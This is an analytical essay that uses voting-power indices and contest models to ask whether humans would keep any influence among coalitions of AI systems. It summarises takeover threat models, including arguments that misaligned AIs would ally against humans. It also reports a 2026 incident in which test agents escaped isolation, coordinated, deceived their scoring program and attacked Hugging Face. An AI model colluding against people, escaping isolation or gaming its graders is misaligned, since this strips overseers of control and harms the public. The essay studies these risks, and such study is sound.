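In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one model represent three groups and told each copy to get the best result for its own group. One representative chose a plan from a list, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff. In twelve games with GPT-4.1, the groups' interests conflicted, but each list contained one compromise that left all three better off. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule, with different access to the representatives' messages.

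Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and each took points from one group, leaving it worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The group that lost under majority rule had as many votes as the others, but two representatives could pass a plan without it. If the quota had been three instead of two, the same votes would have blocked all 15 plans.

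A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played 60 more games under unanimity. Before the final offer, the representative whose group stood to lose could ask for a particular plan, and it always asked for one that would benefit everyone. In one game the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points, and the second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71 instead, and the second representative voted it down.

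Proposers offered a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of the 60 games, even though they needed all three votes. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Across the two conditions, the same representative voted against all 83 offers that would have harmed its group. Its request alone had little effect, but its vote kept the fallback in place. A dummy, whose vote cannot change the outcome, could have made the same request but could not have blocked the harmful plans.

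These games don't show that language models are selfish by nature, because Ali told them to maximise their own group's payoff. Models have more freedom in other experiments, such as the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, so the second player is as powerless as a dummy. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than human subjects did. Such models might also give something to a dummy in a weighted vote, but the dictator game has only one possible recipient, whereas in a weighted vote anything the proposer gives to a dummy can't go to the players whose votes it needs.

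*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies comparing language models with people, finds that the models tend to be fairer, more cooperative, or closer to the strategies that game theory prescribes. A fairer proposer would give something to a dummy, a party with votes but no power, while a proposer closer to game theory would give it nothing. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025), which used three-player trading games with 216 human subjects, found that language models made cautious, concessionary offers that other language models usually accepted. But the models needed their trading partners' agreement, whereas a proposer does not need a dummy's.

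Even a model that follows a fairness rule may give a dummy nothing. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) describes a method for getting language models to share rewards according to the Shapley value. In its example, one agent loses 1 so that another can gain 10. The second agent then transfers 5.5 to the first, which leaves each with 4.5. This is fair if fairness means rewarding agents for what they contribute, but by that standard a dummy in a weighted vote deserves nothing. It would receive a share only if the agents applied a standard that gave everyone a share regardless of contribution.

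Other studies of coalitions among language models do not answer the question because the agents in them do not divide a prize by weighted vote. In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), agents representing Belgian parties negotiate the text of a government programme. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), six agents with different abilities form teams to answer questions.

A simple, direct test would have four copies of a model divide 100 points under [51; 34, 33, 30, 3], with the smallest party allowed to propose in half of the games. If the models behaved as the theory assumes, the smallest party would average 10 points in the games where it could propose and none in the others. Any points it received without the right to propose would have to come from fairness or mistakes. Repeating the games would help tell these apart, since mistakes should become less common with experience.

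### Rules and goodwill

Only one of the three possible sources of a dummy's share, the right to propose, comes from the rules. It gives a dummy a share even if every other party is selfish and makes no mistakes, as in the Baron-Ferejohn model. The other two, mistakes and fairness, depend on the character of the parties that hold the power. Mistakes help a dummy only until the others work out that no coalition needs its vote. Fairness could last longer, but a dummy can't insist on it, because it has nothing the others need that it could withhold if they stopped being generous.

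In the four-party example, each large party expects 30% of the prize when the dummy may propose and a third when it may not, so all three would gain by taking away the dummy's right to propose. If changing the procedure takes the same 51 votes as passing an ordinary proposal, any two of them can do this.

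## Deciding what counts as a party, a weight and a quota among AI systems

The treaty that created the Council of Ministers named its members, gave each a number of votes and set the quota. No document does this for AI systems, and much of their power would come from what they can do, regardless of what the rules allow. We have to decide what the parties, weights and quota stand for before testing whether a small human share of the weight would have any influence, because the result can depend on that choice.

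### What a weight would measure

The voting model fits best if AI systems hold actual votes. Goldstein suggests in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems could take part in democratic institutions, as citizens of existing countries or in a state of their own, because he thinks this would make violent conflict with humans less likely. In such institutions votes add up exactly and the law sets the quota, so the tests used for the Council would apply unchanged. Copying would cause a new problem, because if each AI system had one vote, anyone who could run a million copies of a system would control a million votes.

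Outside an institution, weight could mean wealth, military capacity or the computing power that AI systems run on. The right measure depends on what kind of contest would settle the dispute, because humans might own most of the world's wealth while AI systems operated most of its weapons.

A resource adds to the weight of the party that controls it, even if another party owns it. If a company owns a data centre and can direct the AI systems running there and switch them off, their compute adds to the company's weight. If the systems can act against the company's wishes and it can't stop them, the compute adds to the systems' weight. Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to find it unusually hard to compromise over off-switches, because accepting one would make an AI system less powerful.

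The model assumes that a coalition's weight is the sum of its members' weights. This is true of votes but only roughly true of power. Two armies that can't communicate may be weaker together than the sum suggests, and a small party may have something that everyone needs. If humans had 3% of the compute but ran the only power stations supplying the data centres, no coalition could win without them. The weights would then be misleading, but we could still test whether humans were a dummy, because the definition depends only on which coalitions win.

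Nobody could measure these weights precisely. Goldstein notes that there is no obvious way to convert an AI system's test score into a chance of winning a conflict, and that there are no past wars between AI systems and humans to learn from. So we could never be confident of a result like Luxembourg's, which would have changed if the quota had been one vote higher or lower. Other results leave more room for error. In [51; 34, 33, 30, 3], any two of the three large parties have at least 12 votes more than they need, and any one of them with the smallest party is at least 14 short. Even if each weight were wrong by 3 or 4 votes, the smallest party would still be a dummy.

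The weights could also change quickly. The Council kept its original weights until 1973, but Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain strength relative to humans: more data and compute make them more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve their successors. A test of power would therefore apply only to the weights at the time of the test.

### What a quota would measure

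The quota could be a legal threshold, such as a majority of a company's shares. In a conflict, it would be the share of total power that a coalition needs to prevail over everyone else. Suppose attackers need k times the defenders' strength. A coalition with a share s of the total faces opponents with 1 − s, so it wins if s is at least k × (1 − s). This gives:

**quota = k ÷ (k + 1)**

If equal strength is enough, the quota is 50%. If attackers need three times the defenders' strength, it is 75%.

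The formula assumes that every party outside the coalition fights against it. In the Council, staying away had the same effect as voting no, because a decision needed 12 votes however many members took part. But bystanders in a war help neither side. If a coalition with 60% of the power attacks one with 15% while the others stand aside, it has four times its opponents' strength and wins, although 60% is below the 75% quota.

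The quota can also be below one half. If attackers need only half the defenders' strength to win, the quota is one third of total strength, and two opposed coalitions may each be strong enough to defeat the other. The result then depends on which strikes first. The voting model cannot represent this because it ignores time.

Timing is central to a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein on what they call the polarity problem: whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. In their basic model, the first powerful AI prepares an attack while a second one, which started later, prepares a defence. The first AI ends up alone if:

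**attack time < lag + defence time**

For example, if the attack takes 30 days, the second AI starts 15 days behind and its defence takes 3 days, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the second AI starts 60 days behind, the first AI strikes before the second begins to prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences. In a cyberattack, for instance, the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, although heavy investment may shift the advantage to the defender. If the first AI wins the race, it becomes a dictator in the voting sense, and every other party becomes a dummy regardless of its earlier share.

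### Humans as partners or as the excluded party

The LessWrong forum's page *Multipolar Scenarios* calls a future "multipolar" if no single AI or other agent takes over the world. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that such a future would be safer for humans than one ruled by a single AI. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. A single ruler would then have a 90% chance of being unaligned, but in a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side.

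Whether that tenth could protect anyone depends on the quota and on how the other AIs vote. If the unaligned AIs always voted together, adding more AIs would reduce the aligned side's chance of winning under simple majority. One AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, but with three equally strong AIs, the chance that at least two are aligned is only 2.8%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of AIs is aligned, which in voting terms means enough weight to block a harmful decision. With a quota of 75%, blocking takes more than 25%, so aligned AIs with 10% and humans with 3% would fall well short even together.

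Their case is stronger if the unaligned AIs disagree with one another and need allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Humans might decide a conflict between two equally strong AIs, neither of which they could defeat alone, just as the party with 2 votes can decide between its two rivals in [51; 49, 49, 2]. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that long wars between AIs could harm humans as bystanders. The voting model leaves out this danger because voting itself causes no destruction.

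Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that humans could not protect themselves by playing hostile AIs off against one another, because the AIs would communicate with each other much faster than with humans. (AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems with broadly human abilities or better.) The AIs could hold many rounds of talks before humans had their next turn, and each round would give them another chance to protect their own interests at humanity's expense.

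He illustrates this with a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe secretly makes one nation a good offer to help it trap the other. But the two nations meet many times before either meets the tribe again. The nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in other negotiations. Its rival learns of the plan and makes a better counter-offer, and the two nations then exploit the tribe together.

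Ruthenis also describes more speculative ways for AIs to cooperate. AIs that reason alike might predict one another's choices and keep to a deal they had never discussed. They might also build a successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own and give it all their resources. Humans could not safely join this agreement unless they could check the successor's goals.

A commenter on the forum post *Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* makes a similar argument. He is evidently the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, since he calls the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* his own. He observes that European powers fought each other constantly but still divided much of the world between them, often at the expense of their native allies. The discussion also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, as claiming that 20 superintelligent AIs with different goals would naturally cooperate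 with each other and exclude humans, who could not reliably understand the AIs' code.

Kokotajlo considers a case in which humans and most of the AIs unite against one remaining AI, and asks which party the winners would turn on next. He expects humans to become more of a burden than a help as the AIs grow stronger. Unlike a war, a vote leaves the weights unchanged, so the party with 2 votes in [51; 49, 49, 2] is just as useful to the larger parties in the next vote. If one of the larger parties instead defeated the other with the small party's help and took the loser's resources, the winner would have 98 and its ally 2, making the ally a dummy. Even if they shared the loser's 49 equally, the ally would have only 26.5 and would still be a dummy under simple majority.

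One reply to Ruthenis reads the history differently, describing colonisation as a race between competing powers that rarely cooperated. It adds that the choice of allies seems to have made a difference to native peoples, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. But it does not claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off. The history therefore offers some evidence that a weak party can matter in a war between strong ones, but less that it keeps what it gains.

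The same critic argues that some AIs would be partly aligned with humans. These AIs could unite around what they had in common, as the Allies did in the Second World War, while the unaligned AIs would have no shared goal and would probably fight each other if they won. This objection doesn't depend on clever human diplomacy, but it assumes that some AIs care about humans at least a little, which Ruthenis's scenario rules out.

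In the discussion of Hanson's views, a sceptic who appears to be Hanson accepts that AIs could become powerful but doubts that they would naturally unite against humans. When Kokotajlo compares humanity's position to that of horses, the sceptic replies that horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human served a particular horse. Kokotajlo answers with an imaginary island, Atlantis, whose people hire European workers but refuse to learn European science. After 300 years the Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that the islanders would keep control merely because the Europeans had started out as their servants.

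Power indices cannot settle this dispute, because they count the coalitions that could win and do not predict which ones will form. If Ruthenis is right, humans could be pivotal in many possible coalitions and still be left out of every one the AIs form.

Goldstein's analysis of war instead has only two parties and no quota. Humans and AIs are in conflict over some resources, and each side's power is its chance of winning a war. Fighting destroys part of the resources, so a side with a chance p of winning expects p × (1 − d) of them from a war, where d is the fraction destroyed. If humans have a 30% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20%, they expect 24% from fighting and the AIs expect 56%. A peaceful division can give both sides more, because the 20% that a war would destroy is still there to share. A side that would probably lose can therefore demand a share for keeping the peace,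 whereas a dummy's vote never changes the result.

Goldstein argues that such a bargain could easily fail. The two sides may disagree about who would win, and humans may not trust the AIs to keep an agreement once they have grown stronger. He also limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. Much stronger AIs would lose little by fighting, so they would have little reason to bargain.

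### When several AI systems count as one party

For Goldstein, the AI side could be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union, company or government made up of different AIs. He says this structure matters less than the game the two sides are playing. That is reasonable when all the AIs are on one side, but if humans can ally with some AIs against others, the number of separate AI parties determines which coalitions are possible.

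Suppose 97 AI systems have 1% of the weight each, humans have 3%, and a coalition needs 51% to win. If the AI systems all act independently, humans can decide the outcome whenever 48, 49 or 50 of the systems are in favour, which gives humans a Banzhaf measure of about 0.24. If the same systems combine into three blocs with 34%, 33% and 30%, humans become a dummy.

Combining AI systems into blocs can take away all of the humans' power, but it can't give them power if they were a dummy before. Any vote total the blocs can form could also be formed by their members voting separately, so merging never adds a total to the range where humans are pivotal. Even if we don't know how the AIs will group themselves, we therefore know that humans who are a dummy when every AI system acts alone will be a dummy under any grouping. If humans have some power against a few large blocs, they will still have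 some if those blocs break up, although the amount may change.

Treating humanity as one party doesn't change the answer to whether humans have any power, even though people rarely agree, because humanity is a dummy exactly when every human group is a dummy. Suppose a losing coalition of AIs would win if every human group joined it. If the groups join one at a time, one of them must bring the coalition up to the quota, so that group has some power. Conversely, if any human group is pivotal when it joins some AIs and other humans, then humanity as a whole is pivotal for those AIs.

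This no longer holds if human groups join AI blocs permanently, because their weight then belongs to the bloc. Kokotajlo expects each AI faction to have human supporters at first. These supporters might influence their bloc from inside, as Luxembourg does in Mayer's model of the Benelux countries, but only if the AIs in the bloc accept decisions they opposed.

AI systems might form a bloc because they have the same developer, are copies of the same model, share a goal or can make binding agreements. Kokotajlo counts each model as one party. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its best one to three AIs. He concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything.

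Copies of the same model do not always act as one party. In Ali's bargaining games, giving them different instructions was enough to make them vote against one another's plans.

Agents with a common goal behaved very differently in July 2026, when many AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

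These agents had many of the features of a bloc. Many had impossible tasks, which gave them a common interest in deceiving the program that scored their work. One agent became a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. The agents also developed signals for stopping or vetoing work. Some joined experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group.

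The agents were not completely united. One agent, quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, declined to take part because it judged another agent's activity to be malicious. The roughly 500 agents that used the message board but did not join the attack had not necessarily all refused. According to Wijk and colleagues, the vast majority of agents using the board on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part. The investigators' breakdowns of what the agents did are approximate, because they relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and describe these tools as often unreliable.

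The incident weakens one reply to Ruthenis, that AI systems would have little chance to conspire if engineers ran them as separate services that handled one request at a time and kept no memory of it. OpenAI's agents worked for much longer than a single request would take, and the attempt to isolate them failed. But the incident does not test Ruthenis's main claim, that AIs with conflicting goals would unite, because the agents came from a single developer and had much the same goals.

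To become one party, rival AIs would need a lasting agreement that each could trust the others to keep. AIs might find this easier than humans do if they could inspect one another's code. But a program that can copy itself to another computer is hard to punish for breaking its word, and AIs with very different designs may find one another hard to predict. Without a lasting agreement, AIs that unite against humans but disagree about everything else still count as separate parties in the model, even if humans can never exploit their disagreements.

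### Power and preference

A party can be safe without having power. In [51; 34, 33, 30, 3], suppose the smallest party is humanity and the two largest are AI blocs that want humans to be safe. A proposal to harm humans can then get at most 30 votes from the AI blocs, so it fails however humans vote. But this safety depends entirely on the two blocs' goals. If the bloc with 33 votes changes its mind and joins the bloc with 30, they have 63 votes, and humans and the remaining bloc together cannot stop them.

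A party can also have a lot of voting power and still lose the votes that matter most to it. In [51; 49, 49, 2], humans with 2 votes have the same Banzhaf measure as each of the two AI blocs, but they decide the outcome only when the blocs disagree. If both blocs support a plan to take the humans' resources, it passes by 98 votes to 2.

The Banzhaf measure of 1/2 assumes that the blocs disagree half of the time, as they would if each tossed a coin. This assumption fails if they share interests. Suppose each bloc still votes yes half of the time, but their votes have a correlation r, which is 0 if they vote independently and 1 if they always agree. The chance that humans decide the outcome is then:

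**chance of being pivotal = (1 − r) ÷ 2**

With a correlation of 0.9, this chance falls from 50% to 5%. The correlation may also differ by issue. Two AI blocs might often disagree about how to divide resources between themselves but almost always agree on questions where both would gain at humanity's expense. Humans would then have influence over how the AIs divide resources but almost none over the questions that matter most to their own future, and an average correlation across all issues would not show this difference.

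The Shapley-Shubik index has the same weakness, because it treats every order in which parties could join a coalition as equally likely. If the two AI blocs always join each other before either approaches humans, humans are never the party that completes a majority.

A dummy's score is zero however the votes are correlated. The calculation can therefore show that humans have no influence, but a positive score does not guarantee them influence on the issues that matter most to them. If all the AI blocs vote together against humans, a human share of 3% can block them only if the quota is above 97%.

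## Which distributions among AI blocs leave humans without power

Suppose humans hold 4% of the weight and a few AI blocs share the other 96%. We calculated the results below from invented shares, and they are not forecasts of how AI systems will divide power. Humans have some power if at least one combination of AI blocs falls short of the quota by no more than 4 points. The table gives the humans' Banzhaf measure, which is zero when they are a dummy.

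| AI blocs | Simple majority | Two thirds | Three quarters | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 48% each | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Three with 32% each | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Four with 24% each | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Five with 19.2% each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/32 |
| Six with 16% each | 5/16 | 15/64 | 0 | 1/64 |
| Five with 36%, 32%, 16%, 8% and 4% | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

If two AI blocs each hold 48% of the votes and humans hold the remaining 4%, humans can give either bloc a simple majority. If the threshold rises to two thirds, humans have no power, because one bloc with humans has only 52% and loses, while the two blocs together have 96% and win without them.

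The result is the opposite when three AI blocs hold 32% of the votes each and humans hold the remaining 4%. Humans then have no power under a simple majority but have some when a two-thirds majority is required.

In these examples, raising the threshold from a simple majority to three quarters never gives humans more power, and raising it to two thirds helps only when there are three blocs. Only unanimity gives them some power against every set of blocs in the table.

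### Even and odd numbers of blocs

Under a simple majority, humans have power exactly when the AI blocs can split into two sides whose weights differ by no more than the human share. If humans hold 4 of 100 votes and the closest possible split is 53 to 43, humans have no power, because the heavier side has a majority without them in every split. If the blocs can split 49 to 47, humans can give either side a majority.

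An even number of equal blocs can always split evenly. An odd number can't, so the closest split leaves one side a whole bloc ahead. This gives a simple rule:

**If all AI blocs are equal and each is larger than the human share, a simple majority gives humans power only when the number of blocs is even.**

When the number of equal AI blocs is even, humans with 0.01% of the voting weight would have the same power as humans with 4%, and the same power as each bloc, because any majority of the parties can win. When the number is odd, humans need at least as much weight as a single bloc to have any power, which means 25% against three blocs and about 17% against five. Humans with 4% would have some power against an odd number of equal blocs only if there were at least 25 blocs.

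Similar rules hold for higher thresholds. With a two-thirds quota, humans have power when the number of equal blocs is a multiple of three, because two thirds of the blocs then hold 64%, just below the quota. With a three-quarters quota, the number of blocs must be a multiple of four. Five blocs meet none of these conditions, so humans facing them are a dummy under every rule in the table except unanimity.

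These rules can fail when the blocs are small. If there are nine equal blocs with 10.7% of the vote each, seven of them have 74.7%, just short of three quarters. Human votes can make up the difference, so humans have power under a three-quarters threshold even though nine is not a multiple of four. The two-thirds rule is reliable as long as each bloc has more than twice the human share, and the three-quarters rule as long as each has more than three times the human share.

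In practice, AI blocs would be only roughly equal. Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues study parties whose sizes differ slightly by chance in *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*. In one of their examples, 300 votes fall at random among three parties, so each gets about 100. With a quota of 150, any two parties can win together, so all three are equally powerful. With a quota of 100, the largest party can win alone, even if it has only a few more votes than the others.

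This is because the coalitions' totals cluster around multiples of the average weight, in this case 100, 200 and 300. Small differences in weight can decide which coalitions win only if the quota is close to a cluster. A small extra party such as humanity therefore has no power when the quota is far from every cluster. With three AI blocs of about 32% each, the totals cluster near 32%, 64% and 96%, and the majority threshold falls in the wide gap between the first two. With four blocs of about 24% each, there is a cluster near 48%, just below a majority.

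### When one bloc grows faster than the others

Humans can easily lose their power between two equal blocs. If one of the blocs with weight 48 grows by 10% and nothing else changes, it has 52.8 out of a new total of 104.8, or 50.4%. It then has a majority alone, and humans become a dummy.

Humans have power only while the gap between the two blocs is no larger than the humans' weight. If each bloc has a weight of 48 and humans have 4, either bloc can leave humans without power by growing more than 8.3% while the other stays the same size. A bloc that doubled in strength every year would pass that point in about six weeks.

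The margin shrinks further if both blocs grow faster than humans. Suppose each bloc doubles to 96 while humans stay at 4. Humans still decide between the blocs if the two are exactly equal, but a lead of just over 4% now gives one bloc a majority. At the same rate of growth, a bloc could gain that lead in about three weeks.

Humans can be without power for much longer. If one of three blocs with a voting weight of 32 each grows, humans remain a dummy until it reaches 60, an increase of 88%. It is then close enough to the other two blocs' combined 64 for humans to make a difference. Once it passes 68, it has a majority alone, and humans are a dummy again.

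Four equal blocs are only a little safer for humans than two. If one of them grows by more than a sixth, from 24 to above 28, it and any other bloc have a majority without humans. The remaining two blocs can't reach a majority even with the humans' votes.

With five unequal blocs, the largest could grow from 36 points to 64 without leaving humans powerless, but under a simple majority humans would lose all their power if the bloc with 16 grew to 21. Humans had power only because their votes could give either of two 48-point coalitions a majority. After the growth, a majority takes more than 52.5 points. The coalition that includes the bloc that grew now has 53 and wins without humans, while the other still has 48 and falls short even with them. Humans can therefore lose their power when the weights change, even though they had some at every quota with the original weights.

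### Random divisions of power

Equal blocs are a special case, so it is useful to ask what happens when the shares are random. Suppose three AI blocs divide the 96%, with every division equally likely, and humans always have 4%. Under a simple majority, only the size of the largest bloc matters:

- If it has more than 50%, it wins alone. The chance of this is 3 × (46/96)², or 69%.
- If it has less than 46%, any two blocs can win without humans, and no bloc can win with only human help. The chance is (3 × 46/96 − 1)², or 19%.
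- If it has between 46% and 50%, humans have some power. This accounts for the remaining 12%.

Humans are therefore a dummy in 88% of all divisions, usually because one bloc has a majority. In the other 12%, they seldom have much power. If the blocs have 48%, 30% and 18%, humans can complete a majority with either the largest bloc or the two smaller ones together. These are two of the eight possible AI coalitions, so the humans' Banzhaf measure is 1/4.

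The same method gives the chances under the other rules:

| Rule | One bloc wins alone | No bloc wins alone, but humans are a dummy | Humans have power | Chance of human power if no bloc wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 69% | 19% | 12% | 38% |
| Two thirds | 28% | 49% | 23% | 32% |
| Three quarters | 14% | 63% | 23% | 27% |
| Unanimity | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Humans have power about twice as often when a decision needs two thirds or three quarters of the votes as when it needs a simple majority, but only because a single bloc is less likely to be able to win alone. If we leave out the divisions where one bloc can, the chance that humans have power falls as the threshold rises, until it jumps to 100% at unanimity.

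Under a simple majority, adding a fourth AI bloc makes humans more likely to have power, because four blocs can split into two nearly equal sides in more ways than three can. With four blocs, one bloc has a majority in 44% of distributions, and humans have power in a little over a quarter.

These percentages depend on the assumption that all divisions are equally likely. Boratyn and colleagues make this assumption because, when weights are fixed, a party's power jumps erratically as the quota changes, and averaging over all possible weights smooths out the jumps. Averaging helps to compare rules in general, but it hides the special cases that matter most here. Two or four exactly equal blocs almost never occur in a random draw, but they might well occur among AI systems if rivals copied one another's methods or a treaty required equal forces.

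The assumption also favours a dominant bloc: the largest of the three has about 59% of the total weight on average.

Bachrach and colleagues use two other assumptions, which we can apply to the AI blocs. The first scatters votes at random, as described above, which leaves the parties nearly equal. Under the second, each party's chance of receiving each vote is less than half that of the next larger party, so the largest ends up with more votes than all the others combined.

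With three AI blocs, humans are almost certainly a dummy on either assumption. If each of the 9,600 units is equally likely to go to any bloc, each bloc ends up with very close to 32% of the total weight, and the largest practically never reaches 46%. If each bloc is less than half as likely to receive a unit as the next larger one, the largest should hold at least 55% of the total weight and win alone.

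With two AI blocs, whether humans have power depends on how we assume the units are divided between them. If all divisions are equally likely, the blocs are close enough in size for humans to have power only about 4% of the time. If each unit is equally likely to join either bloc, humans almost always have power. If each unit is less than half as likely to join one bloc as the other, they almost never do. To judge whether humans could hold the balance between two blocs, we would therefore need to know what keeps the blocs equal. With three blocs, humans usually lack power under all of these assumptions.

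### When strength only improves the odds

A legal vote has a sharp threshold, so 51 votes out of 100 win and 50 lose. A physical or economic conflict is less predictable, and the weaker side sometimes wins. Economists describe such conflicts with contest success functions, which relate each side's chance of winning to the resources it commits.

One common version raises each side's strength to a power m. If the two sides have strengths A and B, then:

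**A's chance of winning = Aᵐ ÷ (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)**

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contest Functions* describes the exponent m as a measure of how noisy the contest is. When m is close to zero, each side has a nearly even chance of winning, whatever its strength. When m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, as in a simple majority vote.

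Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations, the standard equations of military combat, are the case where m approaches infinity. The larger force then always wins, after an adjustment for fighting effectiveness. Hirshleifer thinks real combat is somewhat like this, because a side gains enormously when its forces go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger.

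We can use the formula to measure how much humans would matter. Suppose they add their 4 points of strength to one side of a conflict between AI blocs, then switch to the other side. The table shows how far this changes a side's chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Exponent m | 48 against 48 | 64 against 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 38 | 0.3 |
| no limit | 100 | 0 |

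When two AI blocs fight a third and all three have equal strength, the sides have 64 and 32. Under a simple majority, humans would be a dummy here. But if m is 1, they change the odds by 4 points, the same as between two equal sides, because their influence then equals their share of the total strength, however the AI blocs divide the rest.

If m is 10, the results are close to those of a vote. When the two sides are equal, a side's chance of winning is 31% if humans oppose it and 69% if they join it. When the sides have 64 and 32, the stronger side wins about 99.7% of the time even if humans oppose it. Humans are not strictly a dummy in that case, but they have very little influence.

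A long conflict can produce a sharp threshold even if each battle is noisy. Suppose m is 1 in every battle, and the side that wins most of 101 independent battles wins the war. If the AI blocs are split 48 to 48, the humans' choice of side changes the chance of winning each battle by only 4 percentage points, but it changes the chance of winning the war by about 31 points, as much as in a single battle with m at about 8. If the blocs are split 64 to 32, it changes the chance of winning the war by only about 0.2 points. This assumes that strengths stay constant. If the winner of each battle captured resources from the loser, the early battles would matter more.

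When more than two contestants fight separately, each one's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power m, divided by the sum of all contestants' strengths raised to the same power. If humans with 4 points fought alone against two blocs with 48 each, they would have a 4% chance of winning when m is 1, 0.35% when m is 2, and less than one in 100 billion when m is 10. When m is high, almost all of the humans' influence therefore comes from helping one bloc or the other.

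*Contest Success Functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives this kind of formula from a few general assumptions. The key one is that the relative chances of two contestants do not depend on a third contestant's strength. This excludes a war in which a third party helps one of the other two, so we have to treat humans and their AI allies as a single contestant.

An advantage other than numbers can also reduce human influence. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) gives a version of the formula in which one side has a better chance of winning at equal strength, as defenders usually do. If m is 10 and each unit of one side's strength is 20% more effective, the humans' choice of side in a conflict of 48 against 48 changes each side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points instead of 38. With a sharp threshold, humans would be a dummy, because the favoured side's 48 would count as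 57.6 and beat the 52 that the other side has with human help.

### Ratios, differences and the lack of evidence

The formula above depends on the ratio between the two sides' strengths. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative that depends on the difference:

**A's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (B − A)))**

Here e is about 2.718, and k has a similar role to m. With k at 0.2, humans change the odds by 38 points when the sides have 48 each and by 0.3 points when they have 64 and 32. The ratio formula with m at 10 gives the same rounded figures.

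The two formulas give different answers when everyone becomes stronger. If every party's strength doubles, including the humans', the ratio formula gives the same odds as before. The difference formula treats the human contribution as twice as large, and between equal sides that contribution changes the odds by 66 points instead of 38. Its results therefore depend on the units used to measure strength. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes a family of difference formulas that can avoid this problem.

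The formulas also give different results for a side that does not fight. Under the ratio formula, it loses everything as soon as its opponent commits any resources. Under the difference formula, it keeps some chance of success, or some share of the prize if the parties can divide it. Hirshleifer considers this result more realistic where the weaker side has places of refuge, information is poor, or the winner becomes tired or distracted. In such a conflict, humans might keep something even if no AI bloc needed their help, because taking everything would require more effort than it was worth.

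There is little evidence on which formula is right or how large m would be. Jia and Skaperdas say that very few studies have estimated these functions for warfare. One of the two main data sets covers major battles from 1600 to 1989, but most of them lasted a day or less. Hwang, who compared the two formulas using battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, writes that researchers do not agree on which is more plausible.

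Nobody can observe a side's full effort, so researchers use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Jia and colleagues add that the leading formulas fit the available data about equally well, even though they rest on different assumptions.

Evidence about coalitions would be especially useful here, but it is particularly hard to obtain. Jia and colleagues recommend data on contests between two parties, partly to avoid modeling how coalitions form. They also prefer contests between individuals to contests between teams, since team members may coordinate badly or leave the effort to others. They cite an experiment in which people put in less effort in a group than when competing alone. If allied AI blocs had similar problems, two blocs with 32 points each would have a combined strength of less than 64. A third bloc with 32 might then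 be close enough in strength for 4 human points to matter.

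## Choosing rules that give a small party power

Suppose again that three AI blocs hold 32% of the weight each and humans hold the other 4%. Under a simple majority, humans are a dummy. Several changes to the rules would give them some power, but each requires the AI blocs to give something up and works only if someone enforces it.

### Moving the quota

The simplest change is to pick a quota at which humans have power. With these weights, a two-thirds rule (67 votes) gives humans a Banzhaf measure of 3/8, the same as each AI bloc. The blocs lose little power, since each had a measure of 1/2 before.

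The new quota can stop working when the weights shift. If two blocs grow to 36% and the third shrinks to 24%, each pair of blocs has either 72 or 60 votes. Humans could change the outcome only if a group of blocs had between 63 and 66 votes in total, so humans are a dummy again. The parties could recalculate the quota after each shift, but they would have to agree on how to measure the weights. The two blocs that had grown would also have to accept a quota that reduced their power, and their combined 72 votes would let them refuse.

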